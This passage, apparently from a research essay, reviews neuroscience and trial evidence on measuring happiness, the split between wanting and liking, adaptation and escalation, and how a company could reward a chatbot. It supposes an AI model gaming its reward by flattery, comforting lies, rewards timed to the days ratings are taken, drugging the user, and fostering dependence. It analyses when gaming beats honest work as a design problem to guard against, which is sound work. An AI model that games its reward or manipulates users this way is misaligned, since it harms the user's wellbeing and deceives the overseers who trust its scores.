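Ke, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching*, trained decoders on fMRI recordings of 16 people watching an episode of "Sherlock" and 35 watching "Friday Night Lights". Other volunteers watched the same episodes and continuously rated either how aroused they felt or how positive or negative they felt. The decoders used the changing correlations between 122 brain regions to predict these ratings. The table gives the correlation between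 the predictions and the average rating.

| Test | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| New person, same episode | 0.58 and 0.73 | 0.52 and 0.51 |
| New people, the other episode | 0.27 and 0.20 | −0.04 and −0.02 |
| New people, two further productions | 0.23 and 0.23 | −0.01 and −0.14 |

The valence results in the first row look good but were no better than chance. Decoders trained on scrambled ratings also scored about 0.5, because a decoder can learn how brains respond to particular scenes and match those scenes to any set of numbers. A company that tested its decoder on only one programme could easily mistake such a score for evidence that the decoder measures pleasantness.

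Volunteers agreed about valence as much as about arousal, so unreliable ratings don't explain the failure. Separate decoders for positive and negative moments also failed to carry over to the other episode. Measuring the correlations between regions over shorter or longer periods, from 15 to 75 seconds, didn't help either. But Ke and colleagues tested only one kind of signal, and other methods have had more success. In 2023, the psychologist Philip Kragel and colleagues published an fMRI pattern for pleasure that also responded to pleasant tastes and humour in independent tests, and weakened when people took an opioid blocker. This is some of the best evidence for a marker shared by different pleasures, though tastes and humour are a small sample of what people enjoy.

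A decoder of negative feeling can work on new people and still fail in a new situation. One from *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* (2026) worked well in a separate group of 33 people, who did a task similar to the original. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (2026) gave another decoder a harder test, using data from 730 people. The decoder's score rose by 0.69 standard deviations when experimenters provoked negative emotion, as it should have. When people then tried to feel better by reinterpreting what they saw, the score should have fallen, but it rose by another 0.15. A company that rewarded low scores might therefore penalize the assistant for helping the man take a kinder view of a quarrel with his sister.

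A decoder also reproduces errors in the ratings it was trained on. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that part of the euphoria of cocaine may be intense wanting that the user mistakes for pleasure. If so, a decoder trained on the user's ratings would also classify that wanting as pleasure.

### Why dopamine and the striatum are poor targets for liking

Berridge and Kringelbach cite several human findings against using dopamine release as the target, which a company might be tempted to do because popular writing associates dopamine with pleasure more often than any other brain signal. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still rate sweet tastes as normally pleasant. L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, does not raise pleasure ratings. The amount of dopamine a drug releases in the accumbens corresponds much better to how much people want the drug than to how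 much they like it. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses of dopamine-mimicking drugs develop compulsions to gamble or shop, typically without reporting intense pleasure.

Many neuroscientists think dopamine also signals prediction errors. If so, a fully expected pleasure would release little of it. An assistant rewarded for raising the man's dopamine would have reason to replace his reliable nightly chess game with unpredictable prizes, even if he enjoyed the chess more.

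Activity in the striatum is no easier to interpret. *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions* found that activity in its lower part, which includes the accumbens, rose with people's ratings of both wanting and liking, while activity in the pallidum rose only with liking. This makes the ventral pallidum look like a better target. A small lesion there can also abolish a rat's normal pleasure in sugar. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* describes recordings from rodents in which pallidal neurons fired vigorously for sugar but not for very salty water. Once a drug had made the animals crave salt, the neurons fired for salt much as they had for sugar, so their firing evidently depended on how rewarding the taste was at the time.

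But the same small region also carries signals for wanting and learning. In a 2011 experiment, Kyle Smith, Kent Berridge and Wayne Aldridge trained rats to expect sugar after two cues in a row. They interpreted pallidal firing as mainly prediction at the first cue, wanting at the second, and liking at the sugar. A drug that stimulated dopamine in the accumbens increased firing only at the second cue, while an opioid increased it at both the second cue and the sugar. The extra wanting and liking signals came mostly from different neurons, but a few neurons carried both and fired in a faster pattern for wanting.

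*Differential recruitment of ventral pallidal e-types by behaviorally salient stimuli* (Hegedüs, Heckenast and Hangya, 2021) reports similar overlap in mice. Of the pallidal neurons recorded, 54 percent responded to punishment, 48 percent to reward and 32 percent to sounds that predicted one or the other. In some neurons, rapid bursts and single spikes responded differently, which suggests that one neuron may send more than one signal. A device that only counted spikes would mix these signals together.

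The rat experimenters could separate the signals because they recorded single neurons and knew exactly when each cue and each drop of sugar arrived. In a conversation, cues and rewards don't follow a known schedule. A joke may be a reward, a cue that another is coming and a surprise at once, and an fMRI scan would combine the responses to all three across a vast number of neurons.

### Stimulating the brain directly

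A system with access to the brain could raise a marker of happiness by stimulating the brain directly. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to deliver electrical pulses to certain sites in their own brains. Hungry rats often ignored food to do so. Olds called the sites pleasure centres, although in his last publication he left open whether the rats had felt pleasure. Lever pressing measures effort, and an animal may work for something it wants without liking it.

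In a 1991 experiment, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated one of these sites in rats, which made them eat four times as much without liking the taste more. Berridge and Kringelbach add that, if anything, the rats gaped and shook their heads as though the sugar were bitter. The current might still have produced a pleasant feeling unrelated to the food, so Berridge and Kringelbach also re-examined the records of human patients.

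Beginning in the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in people in psychiatric institutions and gave some of them a button to control the current. One young man pressed his about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the staff disconnected it. Heath took this, and the man's apparent euphoria, as evidence of pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach think most such electrodes increased wanting instead. They suggest that everything around a person, including the button, became more attractive, and that he might mistake this for pleasure. A case from 1986 fits their view. A woman with an electrode for chronic pain sometimes used it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She described erotic sensations but also anxiety.

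These cases can't show that stimulation never causes pleasure, since the patients who reported euphoria may have felt it. Patients treated with deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, have reported more varied effects. In 2005, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and colleagues stimulated a region below the front of the corpus callosum in six people with severe depression. Some described a sudden calm or lightness when the current came on, which sounds more like relief than wanting or delight. Four of the six were still much better after six months. In a later trial with 90 patients, however, real stimulation did not work significantly better than sham stimulation over six months.

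Stimulating the accumbens had a different effect in Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues' 2008 study of three depressed patients. Soon after stimulation began, one patient said he planned to visit Cologne Cathedral, and another wanted to take up bowling again. These are desires, and they may matter a great deal to a depressed person, but a company that counted them as pleasure would repeat Olds's mistake.

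### Pictures and videos designed for a brain response

An assistant can't run a current through the man's brain, but it can choose what he sees and hears. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used a program that predicts brain responses to search for pictures that would strongly activate a chosen region, much as researchers search for inputs that drive a language model's internal scores to extremes. They then tested the pictures on real brains. Their most ambitious target was the amygdala, a deep structure involved in emotion.

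The program started with 65 ordinary photographs that it predicted would have almost no effect on the amygdala, and turned them into pictures of highly expressive faces, with smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. Six new volunteers then looked at these pictures in a scanner, along with pictures designed to lower the response and three sets of natural photographs. The designed faces activated the amygdala significantly more than the original photographs did. The attempt to lower the response was less clearly successful.

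The designed faces activated the amygdala about as strongly as the natural photographs with the highest predicted responses, but 78 of 378 brain regions responded differently to the two sets. Two experiences can therefore produce the same score on a marker while other parts of the brain respond differently. The amygdala is also crucial for learning about threats, so a high score would not have meant that anyone enjoyed the pictures.

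Chen and colleagues warn that such a search may exploit the prediction program's errors. They partly guarded against this by checking the pictures with a second program not used in the search, and then with the scanner.

In *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), ten people memorized a picture, then looked at a series of generated images while an EEG cap recorded their responses. The system used the recordings to choose and generate the next images, and people rated later images as more similar to the one they had memorized. In a separate task, the system tried to make the images more pleasant, and the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. That task used people's own ratings as feedback instead of EEG, so it shows that a system can steer images towards higher ratings, but leaves open whether EEG could have guided it to pleasant ones. Li and colleagues also acknowledge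 that quite different images can produce similar EEG responses.

For a large company, the cheapest method would be to optimize predicted brain activity instead of recording it. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. It draws on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people. On the dataset where it did best, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with a group's average response, about twice the correlation between a typical individual's scan and that average. A company could use such a model to screen thousands of videos overnight.

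A happiness score would depend most on the model's predictions for deep brain structures, but these are two to three times less accurate than its predictions for the cortex. It also models the brain as a passive observer, so it cannot represent the man deciding that he has had enough.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether the earlier version of the model could predict which moments of a video people rewatch. For the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, they compared the strength of the predicted brain response in each second with YouTube's record of the most replayed moments. After they adjusted for position in the video, the correlation was 0.06, which was not significantly different from zero or from the 0.04 they got using loudness alone.

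A second program, trained to find replayed moments in the predicted brain activity, seemed to do much better, with a correlation of 0.47. But using the average video's replay pattern as the prediction for every video did just as well. When Sahu and Pandey corrected more carefully for position, the program's predictions matched a video's own replays no better than they matched another video's. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict the typical response smooths out the variation that matters for behaviour.

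Their result clearly excludes only correlations above about 0.14, so a weak link is still possible. The version they used predicts activity only on the brain's surface, which leaves out the accumbens. Replays are also a form of engagement, so even a perfect prediction of them might have tracked wanting rather than liking.

### Whether a cause of pleasure makes a safer target

The best argument for using brain activity as the target is that, if activity at some site actually produces pleasure, an assistant that raises the activity should also raise the pleasure, whatever method it uses. With a marker that only accompanies pleasure, the assistant could raise the marker without raising the pleasure.

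The known causes of pleasure work only in combination. Stimulating one hotspot in the brain doesn't increase liking while another is suppressed, so an assistant that maximized activity at one site might leave the other inactive and raise its score without increasing pleasure.

The company would also be optimizing a measurement of the brain activity that causes pleasure, rather than the activity itself. Holding one's breath changes the blood flow that fMRI measures, so an assistant could raise the signal with a breathing exercise without changing neural activity. Even a perfect marker of pleasure would reward the assistant for a comforting lie about the man's sister.

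Showing that a marker causes pleasure would take several kinds of experiment. Researchers could raise it by unrelated means, such as brain stimulation, music and conversation, and ask people how they felt without telling them when the stimulation was on. If the marker causes pleasure, pleasure should rise by a similar amount each time, even when people don't want the experience to continue any more than before. Lowering the marker should make a favourite song less enjoyable. The posterior ventral pallidum comes closest to passing these tests, since exciting its neurons can double a rat's facial pleasure reactions to sweet tastes and damaging it abolishes them. But no marker has passed all of them in people.

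The last experiment would be to search as hard as possible for experiences that raise the marker, then ask people how the highest-scoring ones felt. If they said those experiences felt no better than an ordinary evening, the search would have found a way to raise the marker without increasing pleasure, even if the site does cause pleasure under normal conditions.

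## Planning for adaptation and escalation over repeated exposure

An experience may give someone less pleasure on the twentieth evening than on the first, while the urge to repeat it stays the same or grows. So whatever the company measures, it has to decide over what period to judge the assistant. If it rewards only the first few sessions, the assistant may learn tactics that soon stop working. If it rewards the assistant for keeping the score from falling, the assistant may learn to make each evening more intense than the last.

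### Adaptation, tolerance, opponent processes and sensitization

Psychologists distinguish several ways a response changes with repetition. Much of the evidence comes from studies of drugs, so it may not apply to conversation.

| Process | What changes with repetition | Where most of the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic adaptation | The pleasure or satisfaction from a good condition fades | Ordinary life, such as income, food and new jobs |
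| Tolerance | The same dose has less effect | Drugs, especially opioids and alcohol |
| Opponent process | An unpleasant reaction that follows the pleasant one grows | Drug withdrawal |
| Sensitization | A response grows, here the wanting that a cue triggers | Drugs, with some evidence from gambling and binge eating |

*Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions* reports that changes in happiness after a new job, a birth or a divorce usually disappear within a few months or a year. These are changes in overall well-being, so they are a poor guide to how fast a nightly joke loses its appeal.

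According to opponent-process theory, a pleasant reaction sets off an unpleasant one that restores the balance, and only the unpleasant one grows with repetition. Suppose the pleasant reaction stays at 8 while the unpleasant one grows from 1 to 5. Net pleasure falls from 7 to 3, and the person feels worse afterwards, when only the unpleasant reaction is left. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) accept that many people take drugs to escape withdrawal but doubt that this is the main problem in addiction. Withdrawal fades within weeks, yet people relapse months later, and cocaine is addictive although its withdrawal is fairly mild.

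Robinson and Berridge find little evidence that drugs usually become less pleasant as an addiction develops. People often raise their dose over that time, but they suggest this may be because people have become tolerant to the drug's unpleasant or disabling effects. They cite a ten-year study in which people who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high. A company that relied on falling enjoyment ratings to detect compulsive use could therefore miss it.

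Sensitization can last for months or years after someone stops taking a drug, but it develops only in people who are vulnerable to it. Robinson and Berridge proposed it to explain drug addiction. They now think that some people become sensitized without a drug, because brain scans of compulsive gamblers and binge eaters show unusually strong responses to gambling or food cues. This evidence doesn't settle whether a chatbot can have the same effect.

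### Why steady happiness can require growing rewards

A model of momentary happiness helps explain how adaptation could lead an assistant to escalate. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose repeatedly between a certain sum of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, participants reported how happy they were right now. The model that fitted best was:

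happiness = w₀ + w₁ × certain rewards + w₂ × expected values of gambles + w₃ × prediction errors

Each term adds up past events but gives recent ones more weight. At the average forgetting factor of 0.61, a pound won five trials ago has 0.61⁵, or about 8 percent, of the effect of a pound won just now. Participants gained money over 150 trials, but their happiness did not rise. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could be due to chance.

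The model explained about 47 percent of the variation in a typical person's ratings, and it also worked for 18,420 people who played a version of the task on their phones. FORRT's replication database entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists a preregistered 2021 study that mostly confirmed the results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* again found, in several other datasets, that prediction errors had more weight than expected values.

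Expected values also have a positive weight, because people are happier while they have something to look forward to. If the assistant lowers the man's expectation by one point, he loses w₂ in anticipation and gains w₃ when the evening turns out better than he expected. Because w₃ is larger, his total happiness under the model is still higher if the assistant tells him to expect little.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows what it takes to keep surprising him. Suppose his expectation starts at zero and moves halfway to each session's reward:

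next expectation = expectation + 0.5 × (reward − expectation)

| Session | Expectation if rewards escalate | Reward needed for a prediction error of 5 | Prediction error if the reward stays at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 47.5 | 52.5 | Almost 0 |

By session 20, the reward is more than ten times what it was, but the prediction error is the same. Stopping also disappoints the user. If the assistant goes back to a reward of 5 in session 21, when the user expects 50, the error is −45.

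Mixing large and small rewards doesn't avoid the problem. Under this rule, the errors add up to twice the total change in expectation, so their average can stay well above zero only while expectations keep rising. But an assistant could exploit a company that asks for ratings only on Fridays. If it gives the man nothing from Monday to Thursday and a reward of 5 on Friday, his expectation halves four times before each Friday. The Friday error then stays at about 4.8, so his ratings would hold steady even though he gets nothing on most days.

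The example covers only the prediction-error part of happiness. Guaranteed rewards also made people happier in the gambling task, and a good meal presumably tastes good even when someone expects it. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* adds that people tend to feel good when they predict correctly in perception tasks. The man may enjoy his nightly chess partly because he knows what to expect.

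Larger rewards may not produce the kind of surprise that affects happiness. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. People's happiness tracked their errors about how likely a reward was, which helped them learn the task, but not their errors about its size, which were no use for learning it.

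Adaptation may also be useful to the person, which would make it hard to design away. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated learners whose internal reward depended partly on how an outcome compared with what they expected and aspired to. In a wide range of settings, these learners explored more and collected more of the actual reward than ordinary learners. They were also less happy, under the simulation's assumption that happiness is the internal reward. They performed poorly when their aspirations were too high.

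The closest test of the model in conversation is *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025). It compared 334 people who had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot with 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics. On nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, and the difference was largest for unpleasant topics such as guilt.

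The researchers had a language model score the tone of each message participants wrote. They assumed a person's first message would be neutral and later messages would match the tone of the first. People whose messages were more positive than expected tended to be happier afterwards. However, someone who is cheering up will write more cheerful messages, so these differences from expectation may be a sign of happiness and not its cause. The experiment also measured happiness after only minutes of conversation, which left little time for adaptation.

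### A month with friendlier and colder chatbots

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer and varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend them. The researchers trained a steering vector on thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and personal, the other formal and detached. The vector is a list of numbers that makes friendly replies more likely when added to a language model's internal activity, in this case that of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

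Adding the vector made the model joke, express simulated emotions and claim experiences of its own, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers varied the model's friendliness by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A written instruction could have had a similar effect, but in simulated tests a user could largely undo it by asking for a different style, and the vector's effect was harder to undo this way.

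In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (emotional topics or debates about UK policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

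The table compares the friendlier models (positive doses) with the colder ones (negative doses). Differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100 unless the table gives another unit.

| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Shrank |
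| Sadness at parting | +6.0 | Grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared only at the end, allowing for earlier intentions |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Compared only at the end, allowing for earlier health |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant | Compared only at the end, allowing for earlier health |

People also felt slightly better right after talking to a friendlier model, but this advantage shrank as well. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting and liking diverged, and that AI built for immediate appeal may make people want more of it without benefiting them.

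They then estimated whether each person's liking (ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was) and wanting (sadness at parting) had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23.0 percent who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. They estimate that one more person joins this group for every 23 people given a friendlier model instead of a colder one. If the friendlier model also discusses emotions and the colder one discusses politics, they estimate one more for every 11.

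### Whether sadness at parting is wanting

These results depend heavily on how far participants agreed each Friday with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Harvard's D3 describes distress at separation as a sign of attachment, which is not the same as wanting. Someone can be sad that an experience is over without feeling a pull to go back to it. The rise in sadness also came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI.

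Participants also did not have to seek out the AI, because the researchers paid them to talk to it on a schedule. Unlike the TikTok experiments, the trial did not measure how hard people would work for access. The closest measure was a choice at the end, when participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either spend time saying goodbye or leave at once. Forty-four percent said goodbye, but the rates for friendlier and colder models did not differ significantly overall. Intentions to seek AI companionship are better evidence that people wanted more, although they may reflect a considered desire more than an urge triggered by a cue.

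The four groups are also crude, because the researchers sorted people only by the direction of change, not its size. Someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to find the AI tedious. Liking rose for 59 percent of participants, and about two-thirds of those who wanted the AI more also liked it more. Wanting and liking the AI more could equally describe an ordinary friendship or a growing dependence.

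The friendlier models also lost little appeal. Their engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the trial, while ratings of the colder models rose by 0.19 points a session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap therefore came from higher ratings of the colder models.

Increasing the steering dose made the models more sycophantic as well as friendlier, so some of their early appeal may have come from agreeing with people.

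In the month-long trial, friendlier models did no more for people's health than colder ones. The confidence interval for the effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any difference was probably very small. Because everyone in the trial talked to an AI, it can't show whether talking to one affects health.

People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Those who discussed politics did better than people who had a single session, while those who discussed emotions did about the same. This suggests that the political debates helped and the emotional conversations did no harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so other differences could explain the results.

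The trial is good evidence that first impressions exaggerate the lasting advantage of a friendly style and that such a style increases attachment. It is weaker evidence that wanting, in the neuroscientific sense, grew while pleasure faded.

### Judging the assistant over a longer period

A company that chose its assistant's style after one session would see the friendly style's early advantage but not its decline. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on such first impressions may be one reason today's models are already so sociable.

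Asking the man next month how he feels is better than asking him now to predict it. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* describes a well-known bias in which people overestimate how strongly they will react to events and for how long. A delayed self-report avoids this bias.

But planning over a longer period can make a bad target worse. Sadness at parting rose over the month, so a company that mistook it for devotion would have thought the assistant was doing better each week. The man's satisfaction with other people could fall at the same time. *New study*, in the newsletter Techno Sapiens, describes a three-week trial by researchers at Oxford and Stanford that included a group without AI. People who regularly discussed personal problems with an AI ended up less satisfied with their human interactions.

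### Variety, breaks and limits on intensity

Variety might slow adaptation because people get used to new and changing things more slowly. Gladstone, Ruberton and colleagues (2024), in *Does variety in hedonic spending improve happiness?*, examined the bank records of 527 British customers. Those who spread their spending on pleasures over more categories were slightly more satisfied with life (a correlation of 0.12). Happiness may also cause variety, since experiments have found that people in a good mood choose a wider range of foods.

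The researchers measured variety with an index that is highest when someone divides their spending equally among many categories:

variety = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share that goes to each category. If the man divides his evenings equally between chess, music and quizzes, his score is 1.10. If he spends 80 percent of them on chess and 10 percent on each of the others, his score is 0.64. An assistant that maximized this index would draw him away from chess even if he never tired of it.

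Variety also differs from unpredictability. Robinson and Berridge report that a cue attracts rats more when a reward follows it half the time than when a reward always follows it. An assistant that offers him a different activity each night, and tells him what it is, is less likely to increase wanting than one that makes him open the app to find out whether there is a prize.

Breaks may let interest recover, but a company can use them to increase engagement as well as enjoyment. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, adapt equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Visits use up interest as predators use up prey, and interest grows back when the user rests. Once the cycle settles, their equations give:

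interest = α / (β × s)

visits = (γ / δ) × (1 − interest) / s

Here s is the share of visits on which the system offers content instead of suggesting a break. The parameter α is how fast the habit of visiting fades, β is how strongly content renews that habit, γ is how fast interest recovers, and δ is how fast content uses up that interest.

Suppose α/β is 0.2 and γ/δ is 10. Without breaks, the man visits 8 times a week and gets something to read or play each time. If the system suggests a break on 60 percent of visits, he visits 12.5 times but gets content on only 5 of them. The breaks have worked if success is measured by counting interactions. Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users built from real datasets, so it is uncertain whether people would behave this way. The method is also not designed to increase pleasure.

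Research on drugs suggests another reason to be cautious about breaks. According to Robinson and Berridge, rats that take cocaine in short binges separated by pauses become more sensitized than rats with continuous access. People who stop taking a drug can crave it more after a month than in the first few days. Chatbots may not affect people the way cocaine does, but a company that introduces breaks should check, both the next morning and several weeks later, how much people want to return.

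A limit on intensity seems the most direct protection against escalation. In the prediction-error example, a cap of 20 on the reward takes effect in session 7. The prediction error then falls from 5 to 2.5 and then 1.25, but it never becomes negative, as it would if the assistant suddenly returned to a reward of 5. The man loses the thrill of ever larger surprises but keeps a reward of 20, which he may still enjoy.

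The company would have to set the cap on friendliness carefully, because a rule against only the most effusive behaviour would permit the dose that produced the most attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked a moderate dose more than the strongest one, and attachment and demand for companionship also peaked at a dose of about 0.5. The median model released in 2025 was as friendly as Llama at a dose of 0.28, and models had been getting friendlier since 2023. A company that increased friendliness as long as users approved would probably stop near the peak in attachment.

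### Pleasures that fade slowly

The company could also favour activities that people are slow to tire of. In *People Are Slow to Adapt to the Warm Glow of Giving*, Ed O'Brien and Samantha Kassirer ran two preregistered experiments with 615 people. In one, participants received five dollars a day for five days and spent it on the same thing each time, either for themselves or for someone else. In the other, participants won five cents in each of ten rounds, for themselves or for a charity. Happiness from giving did not decline, or declined much more slowly than happiness from getting, according to Chicago Booth's *The joy of giving lasts longer than the joy of getting*.

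Chicago Booth's *Want to Be Happier?* offers the possible explanation that people easily compare one thing they receive with the last, while giving has a less obvious result to compare. The experiments lasted days or minutes and involved small sums, so they don't show that the pleasure of giving would last through a year of repetition. They also don't show that people would enjoy giving as much if an assistant kept prompting them.

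Usefulness may last too. Over four weeks, people's ratings of helpfulness did not fall faster for friendlier models than for colder ones, even though the friendlier models lost much of their advantage in how engaging people found them. The man's assistant might do well to help him teach chess to a neighbour's child, which is both useful and generous. But if the company scored the assistant by his happiness after each generous act, the assistant would have a reason to encourage him to give away more than he can afford.

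## Combining several measures into one objective

The company could use the man's visits, his ratings and his opinion of the month as a whole, rather than depend on a single measure. It would then need a rule for combining them into one score.

Suppose the assistant must choose between two kinds of evening. An evening of cliffhangers and praise scores 9 out of 10 for engagement, 9 for ratings and 3 for what the man says about it a month later. An evening of chess scores 6 on all three.

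| Rule | How it works | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Multiplies each measure by a weight and adds them up | Cliffhangers, by 7 to 6 with equal weights |
| Minimum | Counts only the lowest measure | Chess, by 6 to 3 |
| Thresholds | Requires every measure to reach a pass mark | Chess, if the pass mark is 5 |
| One measure under limits | Maximizes ratings while the other measures stay above a floor | Chess, if the floor is 5 |
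| Stopping at good enough | Takes the first option that reaches a target | Whichever comes first, if the target is an average of 6 |

Averaging the measures lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, while taking the minimum does not. The same choice arises in schemes that assess farm animal welfare.

### When gaming costs more than quality

The earlier effort example had one gaming lever. Now suppose the company has three measures, each with its own lever. A unit of effort spent on quality raises all three measures by 1. A unit spent on notifications raises engagement by 2, a unit spent on flattery raises ratings by 4, and a unit spent on a grinning animated face raises the man's smiles by 2. None of the three levers makes him happier.

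An honest assistant with ten units of effort scores 10 on every measure. If the company averages engagement and ratings, an assistant that puts all ten units into flattery gets 40 for ratings and 0 for engagement, an average of 20. Adding smiles as a third measure, on which flattery also scores 0, lowers that average to 13.3, which is still higher than the honest assistant's 10.

When the objective is the minimum of the measures, the assistant can't neglect any of them. With only engagement and ratings, it can put 6.7 units into notifications and 3.3 into flattery, and both measures reach 13.3. With all three measures, its best way to game the objective is to put 4 units into notifications, 2 into flattery and 4 into the animated face. Each measure then reaches only 8, so the assistant scores higher by improving quality.

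The general condition follows from the cost of one point. If a lever raises its measure by g per unit, one extra point costs 1/g units. Raising every measure by one point through the levers therefore costs the sum of all the 1/g terms, while quality does the same for one unit. Gaming fails under the minimum rule when:

1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + … + 1/gₙ > 1

For engagement and ratings, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. Smiles add another 1/2, bringing the sum to 1.25. A measure that is very easy to game adds little. For example, a measure whose lever raises it by 20 per unit adds only 0.05.

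A weighted average can work under the same condition, that the 1/g terms sum to more than 1. If the weights add up to 1, a unit of quality adds 1 to the average, and a unit spent on a lever adds g times the weight of the measure it raises. Quality therefore adds more than any lever if each weight is below 1/g for its lever, which is possible only when the condition holds. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would work here, because each lever would add only 0.8. But to choose such weights, the company would have to know how strong the levers are. If the assistant discovers a kind of flattery that raises ratings by 6, flattery adds 1.2 per unit, which is more than quality adds. The minimum would still work, because the 1/g terms would still sum to about 1.17.

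### A lever that raises every measure

Now the assistant can also get the man to take a drug that makes him eager to talk, generous with his ratings and quick to smile. Each unit of effort spent on this raises all three measures by 1.5 but, again, doesn't make him happier. The table shows how many of the ten units of effort the assistant would spend on quality under each rule, assuming that it reaches any target with as little effort as possible.

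| Rule | Engagement and ratings | All three measures | All three, with the drug available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pass mark of 9 on every measure | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ratings maximized, other measures at least 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Stop once the average reaches 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten units of effort spent on the drug produce a score of 15 on every measure, while ten spent on quality produce a score of 10. The drug therefore ranks higher under any choice of weights, and under any other rule that counts higher scores on all measures as better. Scores above a pass mark or target earn no extra credit, so an assistant might happen to meet one honestly. But reaching a mark of 9 takes six units of effort with the drug and nine with quality.

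The company's protection depends on the minimum number of units needed to game all the measures at once. Suppose it replaces smiles with a second questionnaire, and flattery raises both questionnaires by 4 points per unit. It still has three measures, but gaming them again takes only 0.75 units a point. Having measures that fail in independent ways therefore matters more than having many measures. Even partial overlap can be enough to make gaming the easier option again. If a charming manner raises engagement and ratings by 3 points each per unit, and the animated face raises smiles by 2, raising all three measures by one point takes 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83 units.

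### Pairing wanting, liking and later judgement

The strengths of real levers are unknown, so a designer can't yet calculate this sum for a happiness measure. But earlier evidence gives some idea of which levers the measures share.

| Pairing | Levers that mostly raise one measure | Levers that may raise both |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting and liking, such as visits and ratings on the spot | Notifications and cliffhangers | Flattery |
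| Liking and later judgement, such as ratings on the spot and a monthly survey | A joke saved for just before the rating | Lowered expectations, and politeness if the assistant asks both questions |
| Wanting and later judgement, such as visits and a monthly survey | Notifications and cliffhangers | Dependence, and false beliefs that the man never gives up |

Combining measures of wanting and liking can help because a cue can raise one without the other. But the combination won't detect flattery, which raised both ratings and people's intention to return in the sycophancy experiments.

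Liking and later judgement are a weaker pair if both come from questionnaires, because a change in how the man uses the scale changes both scores. Measuring liking from a facial recording would make the two less likely to share an error, although the recording has errors of its own.

Wanting and later judgement seem to be the best pair of measures to combine. People often regret responding to the tactics that bring them back, and a later survey can detect that regret. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. The pair still fails when someone is grateful for a false belief, and adding liking as a third measure wouldn't reliably expose that. Liking would help when someone keeps using an assistant out of duty and approves of it but doesn't enjoy it.

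### Adding survey answers to a platform's ranking

Social media companies already combine engagement with users' stated opinions of posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. A platform typically ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and other actions, often with hundreds of further terms. Five of the seven also predicted how each user would answer a question about a post, such as whether it was worth their time.

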